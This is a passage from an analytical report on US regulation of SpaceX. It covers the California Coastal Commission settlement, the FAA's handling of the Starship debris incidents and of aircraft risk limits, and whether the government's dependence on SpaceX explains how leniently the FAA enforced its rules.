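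It is less clear whether politics decided the vote. Mike Wilson, who had raised Musk's remarks about retribution, voted in favour of the launches, according to Lost Coast Outpost. But the staff had recommended agreeing to them, so SpaceX had good reason to suspect that politics played a part.

The Commission argued in court that the Air Force had ignored its vote, so the vote had not harmed SpaceX. The judge dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in March 2025 for much the same reason, but let SpaceX revise it. In May he said the evidence of bias was enough for part of the revised case to continue, though not necessarily "compelling", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Political Bias Suit on Launches Poised to Advance* (2025). In July he narrowed the case further.

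SpaceX and the Commission settled in April 2026. The Commission apologised for "improper" political comments and promised to disregard the political beliefs, speech and labour practices of SpaceX and its officers in future decisions. Neither side admitted breaking the law. SpaceX agreed to share data on sonic booms at the Channel Islands, off the Californian coast.

The Commission also gave up any claim that SpaceX needed a coastal permit for Falcon launches from its two Vandenberg pads. Noozhawk's *SpaceX Gets Settlement Apology in Lawsuit Against Coastal Commission* reports that the concession applies "in perpetuity". According to KEYT's *Coastal Commission agrees to apologize to SpaceX* (2026), it covers activities included in current or future federal consistency determinations, so the military can keep SpaceX exempt by continuing to file them. The settlement left open whether beach closures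 and debris dropped in coastal waters require a permit.

The remarks drew attention away from the Commission's evidence about the coast and contributed to a settlement in which it gave up the permit claim without a court ruling on whether Starlink launches are federal activity. They probably did not change the number of launches, since the Air Force also overrode the Commission's unanimous 2025 objection, which was based on missing information.

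### The position in late 2026

The dispute has since become part of a wider federal challenge to California's coastal powers. On 20 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced a review of the state's coastal management programme (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Initiates Review of California Coastal Management Program*, 2026). In November the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the department's agency that oversees state coastal programmes, issued a draft finding that California was failing to carry out its programme properly.

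Newton (2026), in *CA Coastal Commission Rejects Trump Administration Criticisms as “Fatally Flawed”*, reports that NOAA accused the Commission of unjustified hostility towards the oil and commercial space industries. Among other remedies, NOAA proposed that the Commission meet SpaceX. NOAA is itself a SpaceX customer; the Air Force had told the Commission that NOAA used Starlink and that SpaceX launched its payloads from Vandenberg. But NOAA's review also covers offshore oil, pipelines and desalination, and the administration's wish to drill off California explains the review at least as well as any concern for SpaceX.

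California rejected the findings on 30 November. The California Coastal Commission's *California vows to fight unprecedented and politically motivated federal attack* (2026) says that the state has reviewed more than 3,700 projects since 1978 and reached agreement on 96 per cent of them. In *The public comment period is open*, the Surfrider Foundation, an environmental group, counts at least 135 aerospace and launch projects since 1980, with only two objections. That record makes it hard to believe that California is generally hostile to the space industry. It is weaker evidence against SpaceX's complaint of unequal treatment, because both objections appear to concern SpaceX.

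NOAA could make its finding final as early as December 2026 and withhold federal money from the state, including grants worth eight per cent of the Commission's budget. It has also proposed letting federal agencies override any state's objection when they consider compliance too expensive. The FAA has proposed waiving coastal law for launch licences, which would remove another way for California to challenge SpaceX's launches.

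If California does not make the changes NOAA wants, the federal government could eventually withdraw its approval of the state's programme, which it has never done to any state. The Air Force could then increase launches again without consulting the Commission.

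## Starship debris and airline traffic

SpaceX's launches from California mostly disturbed people and wildlife. Starship posed a more serious danger in early 2025, when two of the rockets broke up over the Caribbean with airliners flying nearby. The FAA both licenses launches and runs US air traffic control, so it had to keep aircraft clear of the debris, oversee SpaceX's investigations and decide when Starship could fly again.

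### How the FAA keeps aircraft away from rockets

Before a launch, the FAA closes the airspace where a failing rocket would put aircraft in the most danger. This "aircraft hazard area" covers every place where an aircraft would have more than a one-in-a-million chance of colliding with debris that could seriously hurt someone on board.

The FAA can also map a debris response area, a larger region that stays open unless the rocket breaks up. If that happens, controllers order aircraft out, stop others from entering and hold departures at nearby airports. The area stays closed until the debris has reached the surface, according to the FAA's *Debris Response Areas*. This avoids closing such a large area to airlines for a launch that will probably go well, but it works only if controllers learn of a breakup quickly.

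The arrangement suits a reliable rocket better than an experimental one. When the FAA approved Starship launches from Texas in 2022, it predicted that their effect on air traffic would be "minor or minimal", ProPublica reports. Three of the five Starships launched in 2025 failed in flight. Aaron Boley, a Canadian professor who studies the danger that falling space objects pose to aircraft, told ProPublica that 300 grams of debris could destroy an airliner.

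### The breakup of 16 January 2025

Starship launched from Boca Chica on its seventh full test flight at 5:37 p.m. Eastern time. Mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the returning booster, while the upper stage kept climbing towards the Caribbean. More than eight minutes into the flight, the upper stage stopped sending data, caught fire and exploded.

The FAA requires a launch company to report a failure quickly through a special hotline. SpaceX did not do so immediately, according to FAA documents that The Wall Street Journal reviewed. Controllers in Miami first heard about the explosion from pilots who could see the burning debris, and other FAA officials learned of it from an internal chat.

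The FAA activated the debris response area four minutes after Starship stopped sending data. Fifteen minutes later, SpaceX confirmed that the rocket was breaking up. The FAA normally waits for confirmation of a malfunction before it activates such an area, but it can act sooner if safety requires it. If the agency had waited for SpaceX, aircraft could have kept flying into the area for another 15 minutes.

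At least 11 aircraft were already inside the debris zone when the FAA closed it. ProPublica found from flight tracking data that they all got out within 15 minutes. The FAA kept the zone closed for another 71 minutes, 86 in total, and aircraft waiting outside began to run low on fuel.

Three of those aircraft, carrying about 450 people in total, had to either cross the closed zone or risk running out of fuel over water. A controller told the crew of a JetBlue flight that continuing to San Juan, Puerto Rico, would be "at your own risk". An Iberia flight from Madrid and a private jet declared fuel emergencies and crossed the zone. All three landed safely.

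The closure also created dangers, because controllers suddenly had to reroute or hold many aircraft at once. Staff at an FAA facility in New York described the extra workload as a "potential extreme safety risk". At least two aircraft flew too close together, and a controller had to intervene to prevent a collision. The FAA had also mapped the response area only over US airspace with radar coverage, so a pocket of foreign airspace stayed open even though debris could fall there.

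There is no public sign that the FAA sought a fine for the late notice. It had already fined SpaceX $175,000 for failing to submit collision data before a satellite launch that went smoothly. A late warning to air traffic control looks much more serious, although the FAA's quick action limited the harm.

### Whether the aircraft were in danger

SpaceX called the Journal's report misleading and incomplete. It said on X that public safety had been its top priority in every Starship test and that "No aircraft have been put at risk."

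Some evidence supports SpaceX's position. The debris did not hit any aircraft, and it had a long way to fall, which gave the aircraft below time to leave. Iberia said its flight crossed the zone after all the debris had come down. JetBlue was confident that its flights had avoided the places where people reported debris. According to FAA records, debris fell for roughly 50 minutes, so an aircraft that crossed late in the 86-minute closure may have been safe.

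But the pilots could not have known that at the time. Shana Diez, a SpaceX executive, later told an industry conference that the debris had taken "hours" to reach the ground, which would mean the FAA reopened the zone too early. Light fragments can drift down slowly, so both accounts may be partly right. SpaceX's claim also leaves out the near collision, which didn't require any debris to reach an aircraft. SpaceX could accurately have said that no aircraft was hit, but its claim that no aircraft was at risk is very hard to defend when two crews had to declare emergencies.

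The FAA and SpaceX also gave different accounts of where the debris fell. SpaceX said any surviving pieces would have fallen within the "designated hazard area". Wccftech's *FAA Confirms SpaceX Starship Flight 7 Mishap Investigation* quotes the FAA as saying it activates a response area only when debris falls outside the airspace closed in advance. Debris landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, and damaged a car. The islands were inside the response area, so SpaceX may have been using "hazard area" loosely to cover both areas.

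Better data could settle much of this, but the FAA has refused to release details that would show where the debris fell. ProPublica obtained a heavily redacted copy of the report that SpaceX sent the FAA two weeks after the explosion. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) describes how SpaceX used videos taken by tourists at a resort and on cruise ships to count and track the pieces. The method was resourceful, but it suggests that neither the company nor the government had good enough instruments to follow the debris.

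### The March flight

The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 80,000 pilots, asked the FAA to suspend Starship tests until SpaceX had found and fixed the cause of the January failure. On 26 February 2025, the FAA instead cleared the next flight while the investigation was still open.

FAA rules introduced during Trump's first term allow this early return to flight. Kelvin Coleman, who headed AST at the time, told ProPublica that the FAA had first confirmed that Starship's safety-critical systems, such as the one that destroys the rocket if it goes off course, had worked in January. He said the risk from the breakups was "within the acceptable limits of our regulations".

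This is a reasonable test of whether a rocket will stay away from towns. It is less useful for judging the risk to airliners, because a rocket that breaks up within its intended corridor can still scatter debris across a busy air route. The January flight had also exposed failures in reporting and airspace planning, which a working self-destruct system does not correct.

Starship flew again on 6 March. Some of its engines cut out just over eight minutes after launch, and it spun out of control and exploded over the Caribbean. At least five aircraft were in the response areas. Passengers on a Frontier Airlines flight watched the debris from their windows before the pilot announced that he was turning back.

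The FAA had improved its preparations. It had told pilots about the possible debris zones an hour and 40 minutes before launch, and had closed the gap over foreign airspace. It activated the zones within two minutes and reopened them about half an hour after the explosion. No aircraft reported a fuel emergency. The closure still diverted 28 aircraft, put 40 in holding patterns and delayed 171 departures, according to Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut* (2026).

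The FAA reopened the airspace because the Space Force told it that all the debris had come down. The Space Force later acknowledged to ProPublica that it had relied on computer models and had not tracked the debris in real time. John Crassidis, an aerospace engineer at the University at Buffalo, said such a prediction was at best "an educated guess". The Space Force has the expertise to advise on debris. It is also a major SpaceX customer, but there is no sign that its need for rockets affected the advice.

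The FAA was permissive in letting Starship fly in March, since it could have waited for the investigation to finish. NASA wanted Starship for its Moon landing, but there is no public record of it asking the FAA to hurry. Musk was also leading the administration's cost-cutting effort at the time, so his political influence is at least as plausible an explanation as NASA's needs. The FAA may simply have followed its usual practice and trusted the safety systems too much.

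### Britain's complaint and the May flight

Britain asked the US government in mid-May 2025 to change Starship's route or take other precautions, because it feared for the safety of its Caribbean territories. The next day the FAA announced that it had approved Starship's ninth flight, but SpaceX could not launch until the agency either closed the investigation into the March failure or allowed Starship to fly again before the investigation ended. The FAA allowed the earlier flight a week later. The agency had also just decided to let SpaceX launch up to 25 times a year from Texas.

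The FAA did not give Britain a new route, but it took much stronger precautions. It closed airspace in advance along a corridor stretching 1,600 nautical miles from the launch site and required SpaceX to launch outside peak air traffic hours. It also advised the main airport in the Turks and Caicos to close during the launch. The FAA expected the closures to affect at least 175 flights.

The FAA attributed the larger closure to a new safety analysis and SpaceX's plan to reuse a booster. Coleman later said that Starship's earlier failures and the concerns of Caribbean governments had also influenced the decision. These governments, which had no need to buy Starship, therefore seem to have helped make the FAA more cautious, though they could not stop the launch.

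On Starship's 27 May flight, the booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico, and the upper stage later broke up over the Indian Ocean. The FAA activated a response area for the booster but had to divert only one aircraft and hold another for 24 minutes. All the debris fell inside the airspace closed in advance, according to the FAA statement in Ex Terra JSC's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9*.

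The March and May failures happened in different places, so comparing the numbers is not a fair test of the new precautions. Still, airlines can plan around a closure announced in advance, while an emergency closure affects aircraft already in the air with limited fuel. The wider closures made passengers safer by shifting more of the burden of Starship's testing to airlines and their customers.

The FAA required an investigation only into the loss of the upper stage. Before the launch, it had approved SpaceX's request for "test induced damage exceptions", so certain expected failures, including the loss of the booster, would not count as mishaps. These exceptions are sensible when a company deliberately tests a rocket to its limits over empty sea, but they also make the number of mishap investigations a poor measure of how often Starship fails.

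### The suspended safety panel

FAA leaders convened a panel of experts in February 2025 to re-examine the danger that rocket debris poses to aircraft. Some members were upset when the FAA allowed the March launch before they had finished reviewing the January explosion, according to the Journal's sources. By May the panel had identified several high risks, including overloaded controllers and aircraft that might have to declare an emergency or divert suddenly to another airport.

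The FAA suspended the panel in August. It said it was already carrying out most of the panel's safety recommendations and needed to consult more experts, including some outside the United States. An FAA official wrote in an internal email that the agency would deal with debris at a different policymaking level. The FAA also said it would "not hesitate to act" if further safety measures were needed.

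The FAA's first reason has some support because the agency had given pilots more warning and closed more airspace. Foreign experts were also an obvious choice because much of the debris fell in or near foreign airspace, but the FAA could have added them to the existing panel. FAA policies call for such reviews to address safety risks. Current and former officials told the Journal that the agency would be troubled if an airline or aircraft maker stopped a safety review before fixing the problems.

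The pilots' union remained unconvinced. In October 2025 Steve Jangelis, who leads its aviation safety work, wrote to the FAA of a "high potential" for debris to strike an aircraft and kill everyone on board. He called the FAA's dual mandate a direct conflict of interest. He has also said the FAA activated only one of four Starship response areas within the required six and a half minutes, partly because SpaceX was slow to respond.

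That count is hard to reconcile with the published times. The FAA activated the January area four minutes after Starship stopped sending data, and the March areas less than two minutes after the explosion. The union may be counting from the first sign of trouble. The FAA could resolve the disagreement by publishing the time of each failure, each call from SpaceX and each activation.

### The safety alert and the withdrawn debris rule

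On 8 January 2026 the FAA formally warned airlines and pilots that rocket launches "could significantly reduce safety". It was the first such alert to address launches or reentries, out of about 245 issued in two decades, according to ProPublica, which had published its investigation of the Starship failures the same day.

The FAA's alert, *Airspace Management Considerations for Space Launch Activities*, advised airlines to carry enough fuel for holding and to choose alternative airports before departure. It also warned that debris could fall outside a response area, and that the FAA did not map such areas over oceans without radar coverage. The FAA had closed one gap in foreign airspace before the March 2025 flight, but aircraft over the open ocean still lacked the same protection.

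The advice was useful but not binding, and it placed the burden on airlines, which can carry extra fuel but can't make SpaceX report a failure faster. Diez had suggested a better long-term answer in February 2025, when she said controllers should be able to track rockets and their debris in real time and treat a breakup almost like bad weather. She saw no technical reason such a system couldn't exist.

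A week after the alert, the FAA withdrew a proposed rule that would have required companies to remove their discarded rocket upper stages from orbit within 25 years (dates from FOD News' *FAA Issues SAFO 26001 Warning Pilots of ‘Extreme Safety Risk’*). The agency had proposed the rule in 2023, under Biden, in *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages*. An abandoned stage can collide with satellites or fall back to Earth in an unplanned location.

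SpaceX had told the FAA that the proposal "grossly underestimates the costs", as ProPublica reports, and other companies had questioned the agency's legal authority. The FAA said it needed to study the costs, its authority and the 40 comments it had received, according to FOD News' *FAA Kills Proposed Rule Requiring Rocket Upper Stages to Deorbit*. But SpaceX also has reason to want less debris, because its Starlink satellites regularly manoeuvre to avoid collisions.

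The withdrawal is better evidence of the FAA's reluctance to impose new costs on the launch industry than of a favour to one company. It did not weaken any existing rule, and the proposal would not have prevented the Starship breakups, which happened before the rocket reached orbit.

### The grounding of 2026

Starship's twelfth flight, on 22 May 2026, was the first with a larger and more powerful version of the rocket. The upper stage reached the Indian Ocean as planned, but the booster could not restart enough engines to slow down, so it hit the Gulf of Mexico at high speed. The FAA put five aircraft in holding patterns and delayed six departures. It received no reports of injuries or damage to public property.

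Five days later the FAA grounded Starship until SpaceX completed an investigation, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). The agency closed the case on 13 July. The separation of the two stages had damaged the booster with heat and pushed it into an unexpected position, and the engine alarms had the wrong settings. SpaceX identified four corrective actions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's next test flight* (2026).

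The FAA therefore finished its review of the May 2026 failure before the next launch, although that failure had endangered far fewer aircraft than those of early 2025. A full investigation does not always keep SpaceX grounded longer than an early return to flight would. SpaceX waited 52 days for clearance after the May 2026 failure, compared with 41 days after the January 2025 failure and about 11 weeks after the one in March 2025.

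Starship has since become more successful. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, and on 14 November the launch tower caught a returning upper stage, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). But its flights affect more air traffic. In February 2026 the FAA approved new routes that it expects to disrupt more than 13,000 aircraft operations a year. The pilots' union had objected to Starship flying over populated parts of Florida before it became more reliable.

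The FAA is also revising its launch safety rules. In November it proposed changes to the requirements for stopping a failing flight and controlling reentry risk, according to Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026). The proposals would change how companies show they have protected the public from an accident with several casualties. They are open for comment until 9 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), and a broader overhaul is due in 2027.

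### The limit of 6,412 aircraft a year

The FAA weakened one protection for airliners in June 2026, while Starship was still grounded. Until then, no more than 6,412 aircraft in any 12-month period could fly through the outer hazard zones around launches and reentries. The agency's Executive Safety Council removed that limit in a memo dated 8 June, according to *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026), a report for the aviation news service The Air Current. The most dangerous inner zones remain closed to aircraft.

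Air traffic controllers normally allow any one hazard at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal accident on a flight. Meeting that standard for rocket debris would require enormous airspace closures. The FAA therefore accepted a risk of up to one in ten million per flight, a hundred times higher, but limited how many flights could face it.

The FAA's *Application of the Acceptable Level of Risk to Space Missions* (2024) explains where the limit came from. The agency wanted to be 95 per cent confident that debris would not cause a fatal accident in 80 years, roughly a human lifetime. That permits an average of one fatal accident every 1,560 years, or 6,412 flights a year if each flight carries the maximum risk.

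A calculation made for this report estimates the effect of more traffic. If *N* aircraft cross the zones each year, and each has a risk *p* of a fatal accident, the expected number of accidents in 80 years is 80*Np*. If accidents are independent, the chance of having none is e^(−80*Np*). With 6,412 aircraft a year, a 95 per cent chance of no accident implies a risk of about one in ten million per crossing, which matches the FAA's maximum. With ten times as many aircraft at the same risk, the chance of no accident falls to about 60 per cent, and the average gap between accidents falls from 1,560 years to 156.

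The same formula gives the other results below. The middle row assumes 1,000 launches a year, Trump's target for 2030, and 12 exposed flights per launch.

| Exposed flights a year | Chance of no fatal accident in 80 years at a risk of 1 in 10 million per flight | Same chance at a risk of 1 in 100 million per flight |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6,412 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 12,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 64,120 | 60% | 95% |

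The FAA's *Application of the Acceptable Level of Risk (ALR) to Space Missions* (2023) gives 12 flights per launch as the average for 2020 and 2021. At that rate the old limit allowed 534 launches a year. The 204 commercial operations that the FAA authorised in fiscal year 2025 would have exposed about 2,450 flights, well below the limit, so removing the limit matters mainly for future growth. SpaceX's proposed 456 launches a year from Texas would use about 85 per cent of the old allowance, and possibly more if Starship's routes are busier than average.

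The results for a risk of one in ten million are a worst case. Many of the flights counted toward the limit passed through the less dangerous edges of the zones, and the FAA says a flight's average risk is about a tenth of the value marked on its risk maps. If the true average is one in 100 million, traffic could grow tenfold and still meet the original 95 per cent target. But these estimates depend on models of how rockets fail and debris falls, which Starship's early flights gave good reason to doubt.

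A fixed limit was arguably crude, because it treated a flight through the edge of a zone the same as one through a more dangerous part. It was also unusual, since US air traffic control had not traditionally limited the total risk to all aircraft, according to a 2018 paper published by ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency. Air traffic control had instead held each flight to the much stricter one-in-a-billion standard. The FAA appears to have kept the exception to that standard while removing the limit that helped to justify it.

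The FAA had warned against this in 2024, when it wrote that the policy's conditions "cannot be applied piecemeal". It could instead have limited the combined estimated risk of all exposed flights, which would have allowed many low-risk flights while keeping the 95 per cent target. Unless the FAA can show that the average risk has fallen enough to make a limit unnecessary, the change fits the definition of softened enforcement by weakening a rule, because it trades some public protection for more launches.

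The new policy helps every launch company, though SpaceX gains the most because it launches most often. There is no public evidence that SpaceX, NASA or the Pentagon asked for it. The memo came four days before SpaceX's shares began trading, but the timing does not show that one caused the other. The growing number of launches gave the FAA an independent reason to change the limit. The FAA also kept the company's most important new rocket grounded throughout the share sale, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to help the sale.

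## Whether dependence explains the enforcement record

If the government's dependence on SpaceX softened enforcement, the FAA should have become more lenient as that dependence grew, and it should have been most lenient with the Falcon 9, the rocket NASA and the Pentagon needed most. The FAA did not become more lenient, at least up to 2024. It did treat the Falcon 9 most leniently, but the Falcon 9 was also the most proven rocket in the industry, which could explain its treatment just as well.

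### The cases side by side

| Case | What did the rule require? | What did SpaceX do? | What could the regulator have done? | What did it do? | Did a government customer intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN8, 2020 | Keep public risk under a limit | Launched after the FAA refused a waiver | Fine SpaceX or suspend its licence | Paused testing for seven weeks, no fine | Not publicly |
| Starlink launch, 2022 | Send collision data to the FAA | Did not send it directly | Fine SpaceX | Proposed $175,000, which SpaceX paid | Not publicly |
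| First full Starship flight, 2023 | Investigate the failure and fix its causes | Lost the rocket and wrecked the pad | Ground Starship, require a full impact statement | Grounded it for months, wrote a shorter review | A NASA official warned of Moon delays |
| Two Falcon launches, 2023 | Follow the licence | Made changes the FAA had not approved | Fine SpaceX or suspend its licence | Proposed $633,009, outcome unknown | Not publicly |
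| Falcon 9 failures, 2024 | Investigate each failure | Asked to fly again early | Wait for the final reports | Cleared the rocket within two weeks each time | NASA joined one FAA review |
| Vandenberg, 2024–25 | Fit the state's coastal policies | Launched more often than the state had agreed | Object | Objected twice | The Air Force overrode the state |
| Starship breakups, 2025 | Report and investigate failures | Reported one late, asked to fly again early | Fine SpaceX, suspend its licence or wait | Allowed early flights, no known fine | Not publicly |
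| 25 Texas launches a year, 2025 | Study the environmental effects | Asked for five times as many launches | Require a full impact statement | Approved them after a shorter review | Not publicly |

A government customer openly helped SpaceX past a regulator in only one of these disputes, at Vandenberg, and that regulator was a state commission.

The FAA's penalties rose between 2020 and 2024, even as the government came to depend more on SpaceX. The agency is not known to have proposed a fine against the company since Trump returned to office in January 2025. The government needed SpaceX about as much in spring 2025 as it had in autumn 2024, so the change of administration fits the timing better than dependence does.

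That comparison rests on very few cases. Launch companies rarely face fines, as Payload notes, and SpaceX's late report of the January 2025 breakup is the only later incident that gave the FAA clear grounds for one. If the FAA had an unrelated reason for not fining SpaceX over that report, the pattern disappears.

Permissive licensing also began before Trump's return. The FAA had refused to waive the risk limit for SN8, but in 2024 it waived the limit on expected casualties for Starship flights that stop just short of orbit. According to the FAA's *Notice of waiver*, it had classed those flights as suborbital, so one limit covered the whole flight. An orbital mission gets separate limits for launch and reentry. There is a reasonable technical case for treating these near-orbital flights like orbital missions, so the waiver can be explained without NASA's Moon schedule.

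### The Falcon 9 groundings of 2024

Falcon 9 had flown successfully more than 300 times in a row when its upper stage failed on 11 July 2024. A cracked sensor line leaked liquid oxygen, the engine was damaged when it restarted, and the rocket left its Starlink satellites in too low an orbit. Four days later, SpaceX asked to resume flights during the investigation, according to Scientific American's *After Falcon 9 Rocket Anomaly, SpaceX Seeks Rapid Return to Flight* (2024). The FAA found that the failure involved "no public safety issues" and agreed on 25 July. SpaceX removed the sensor and flew again two days later.

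NASA, which was waiting for the Falcon 9 to launch a cargo craft and then a crew, also took part in the FAA's review. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches Falcon 9 return to flight mission* (2024) quotes Sarah Walker, a SpaceX manager, as saying that NASA "officially had a seat at the table" when the company and the FAA went through the data.

NASA needed the rocket within weeks and was present while the FAA decided whether to let it fly again. That is closer to direct evidence that dependence affected enforcement than anything in the disputes over fines. But it doesn't show that NASA pressed for a quick answer. NASA's engineers knew the rocket well, and the FAA routinely coordinates with NASA after a mishap. NASA also had a strong reason for caution, because its astronauts would soon be on board.

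On 28 August a booster caught fire and tipped into the sea after landing on a ship. The FAA said it would ground the Falcon 9 until the investigation was complete, according to Michigan Public (2024). Two days later the agency let the rocket fly with the investigation still open. Florida Media Now's *The FAA Clears Falcon 9 To Resume Launching* (2024) reports that the FAA closed both this investigation and the July one on 11 October. A booster that falls over on an uncrewed ship endangers nobody ashore, so a two-day grounding may have been long enough.

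The next failure did involve a possible danger to the public. On 28 September, the upper stage of the Falcon 9 that launched NASA's Crew-9 mission came down outside the planned part of the Pacific. The FAA grounded the rocket for 13 days, except for the launch of Hera, a European asteroid probe. SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Approves Falcon 9 Return to Flight* (2024) reports that the FAA approved that launch on 4 October, the same day SpaceX submitted its findings.

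Hera had a short launch window and a hurricane was approaching Florida, but the FAA's stated reason for the exception was safety. Hera's upper stage would not return to Earth, so the same fault could not drop it in the wrong place, according to SpaceNews. If dependence had driven the decision, one would expect the first exception to go to NASA or the Pentagon, but it went to a foreign agency whose flight happened to avoid the hazard.

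### Companies the government needed less

The FAA cleared the Falcon 9 much faster than other rockets.

| Rocket | Month of failure | Days until the FAA cleared it or closed the case | Why the government wanted it |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | July, August and September 2024 | 14, 2 and 13 | Crews, cargo and military satellites |
| Starship (SpaceX) | April 2023, January 2025, March 2025 and May 2026 | 209, 41, 77 and 52 | Future Moon landings |
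| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | January 2025 and April 2026 | 74 and 33 | Future second source |
| Electron (Rocket Lab) | September 2023 | 36 | Some small satellites |
| New Shepard (Blue Origin) | September 2022 | 380 | Short research flights |
| SpaceShipTwo (Virgin Galactic) | July 2021 | 27, counted from the grounding | Short research flights |

The median wait was 13 days for the Falcon 9, about 65 for Starship and 36 for the other companies' rockets. If the FAA had assigned these 12 waits at random, the Falcon 9 would have had a 1 in 220 chance of getting the three shortest, so its faster treatment probably wasn't due to chance. But the Falcon 9 was both the most needed rocket and the most proven one, and more Falcon 9 cases would not show which of these explains the shorter waits.

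Starship helps a little in separating the effect of NASA's dependence from that of a rocket's record, because NASA needed it for the Moon but it was unproven. Its waits were generally longer than Electron's, which suggests that a rocket's record mattered more than NASA's plans.

The strongest evidence that a needed company got quicker service is the slower handling of Blue Origin's New Shepard, though it is only one example. New Shepard carries tourists and experiments on flights of about ten minutes. It had flown more than 20 times, and the government hardly needed it. In September 2022, an engine nozzle failed on an uncrewed flight, and the capsule escaped safely. The FAA closed the case more than a year later and required 21 corrective actions. The repair may explain some of the delay, because Blue Origin had to redesign engine parts, whereas SpaceX could just remove a sensor. But Blue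 Origin had published its explanation of the failure six months before the FAA closed the case, so the regulator may also have caused some of the delay.

The FAA's treatment of Virgin Galactic in 2021 looks more like its treatment of SpaceX over SN8. Virgin Galactic's spaceplane left its assigned airspace for less than two minutes while carrying the company's founder, Richard Branson. The FAA found that the company had failed to report this as required. It grounded the spaceplane for 27 days, accepted changes to the company's procedures and announced no fine. The government could easily have done without Virgin Galactic, so the FAA in 2021 seems to have preferred correction to punishment whether or not the government depended on the company.

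The FAA also lets other companies investigate their own mishaps, a practice that critics of the SN8 decision had treated as a concession to SpaceX. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 50 mishaps in 433 commercial launches between 2000 and January 2023. In every case where the FAA was in charge, it let the company lead the investigation, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023). The FAA estimated that leading the investigations itself would take 10 to 20 times longer, as Payload's *The GAO Calls on the FAA to Improve its Mishap Investigation Process* reports.

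GAO complained that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when a company should not investigate itself. By September 2025 the agency had reviewed its investigation process, as GAO asked, but still had not supplied any criteria. A regulator that always lets companies investigate themselves isn't favouring any one of them, but it also cannot show that it considered the alternative.

Two failures on 16 January 2025 allow a closer comparison. New Glenn lost its booster during a landing attempt, and Starship broke up over the Caribbean later that day. The FAA accepted both companies' findings on 31 March. According to Flying's *FAA Concludes Blue Origin, Space X January ‘Mishap’ Investigations*, Blue Origin had to make seven corrections before its next launch. Roulette (2025) reports in *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes* that SpaceX had already flown again by then, after telling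 the FAA it had made 11 corrections. Blue Origin would have benefited less from an early return to flight because its next rocket was not ready.

The FAA acted faster after New Glenn failed again in April 2026. It accepted Blue Origin's findings by 22 May, according to ISS Tracker's *FAA requires mishap investigation into latest Starship launch*. By then NASA was counting on Blue Origin as a possible lander supplier for Artemis III, and the Miami Herald describes the quick result as a relief for NASA. That fits the dependence explanation, but the FAA may also have moved quickly because the failure, which stranded a satellite in orbit, posed little danger to people below.

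### Musk's place in the government

Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 election, most of it to help Trump. He then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort, from January to May 2025. Within weeks, he had influence at the FAA.

Three SpaceX engineers became temporary, unpaid FAA employees while keeping their jobs at the company. Ethics waivers obtained by Politico (2025) let them work on matters with a "direct and predictable effect" on SpaceX. A Transportation Department lawyer signed the waivers the day after Duffy announced that SpaceX workers would visit an air traffic control facility. One of the engineers, Theodore Malaska, reportedly warned FAA staff that if they impeded his work, he would report them to Musk and they could lose their jobs. The Independent, citing Bloomberg, links the warning to a plan to install thousands of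 Starlink terminals in the air traffic system.

The FAA was therefore becoming a SpaceX customer as well as its regulator. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office lists other reported dealings, including that the FAA considered moving a $2.4 billion communications contract from Verizon to SpaceX. Warren is a Democrat and a determined critic of Musk, and her list repeats press reports, some about plans that may never have been carried out.

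These dealings concerned air traffic equipment, and there is no public evidence that the engineers worked on launch licences or fines. Trump had said that if Musk's government work conflicted with his companies' interests, "we won't let him go near it". But staff at AST could see what was happening elsewhere in the agency. A former employee told ProPublica in early 2025 that people there were nervous. Officials in that position might avoid confronting SpaceX without anyone asking them to.

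Musk's personal influence cannot explain everything, since Trump ordered looser launch rules in August 2025, after the two men had fallen out.

The FAA's decisions before the election only partly fit SpaceX's claim that the Biden administration singled it out for political reasons. The agency proposed its largest fines during the campaign. But less than four weeks later the same officials cleared the Falcon 9 to fly again, and the next day they approved Starship's fifth flight, well before the date they had forecast. A politically motivated regulator could easily have delayed both rockets until after the vote.

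Before Trump's return, Congress was also pressing the FAA to go faster. In *Opening statement of Space Aeronautics Subcommittee Chairman Babin*, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, complained in September 2024 that Chinese astronauts might reach the Moon while red tape held American companies back. He was worried about the whole industry, and his argument would have been just as strong if NASA had had three companies able to do SpaceX's work. He later joined Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, in asking GAO to review launch licensing, so Musk's allies were not the only ones who wanted quicker approvals.

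### An office of about 160 people

AST's workload grew much faster than the office did. It oversaw 26 launches in 2019 and 157 in 2024, according to ProPublica. The Congressional Research Service reports that AST had 158 employees in August 2024, and that 65 to 70 per cent of them worked on licensing. That left about 50 people for everything else, including inspections and mishaps. Its budget was about $42 million, less than one per cent of the FAA's.

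GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024) found that AST had trouble filling its posts. According to Gallagher, new staff can need up to two years of training. The administration's staff reductions made these staffing problems worse. Kelvin Coleman, AST's head, took a voluntary departure offer in 2025. By that May, acting officials held the deputy's post and every director-level post.

Short staffing can explain much of the FAA's everyday restraint, because a small office has good reason to let companies investigate themselves and to rely on their data. It explains the fines less well. Lawyers in the FAA's aviation litigation division wrote the September 2024 notice, so a staff shortage at AST, the FAA's commercial space office, need not have stopped the case. The FAA also proposed its largest fines in one of AST's busiest years.

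A weak regulator also had drawbacks for SpaceX. One of its vice-presidents, William Gerstenmaier, told the Senate in 2023 that Congress should double AST's funding, and warned that the regulatory system was "at risk of collapse". The company wanted faster approvals, which more staff could provide, though the same staff could also have inspected it more closely.

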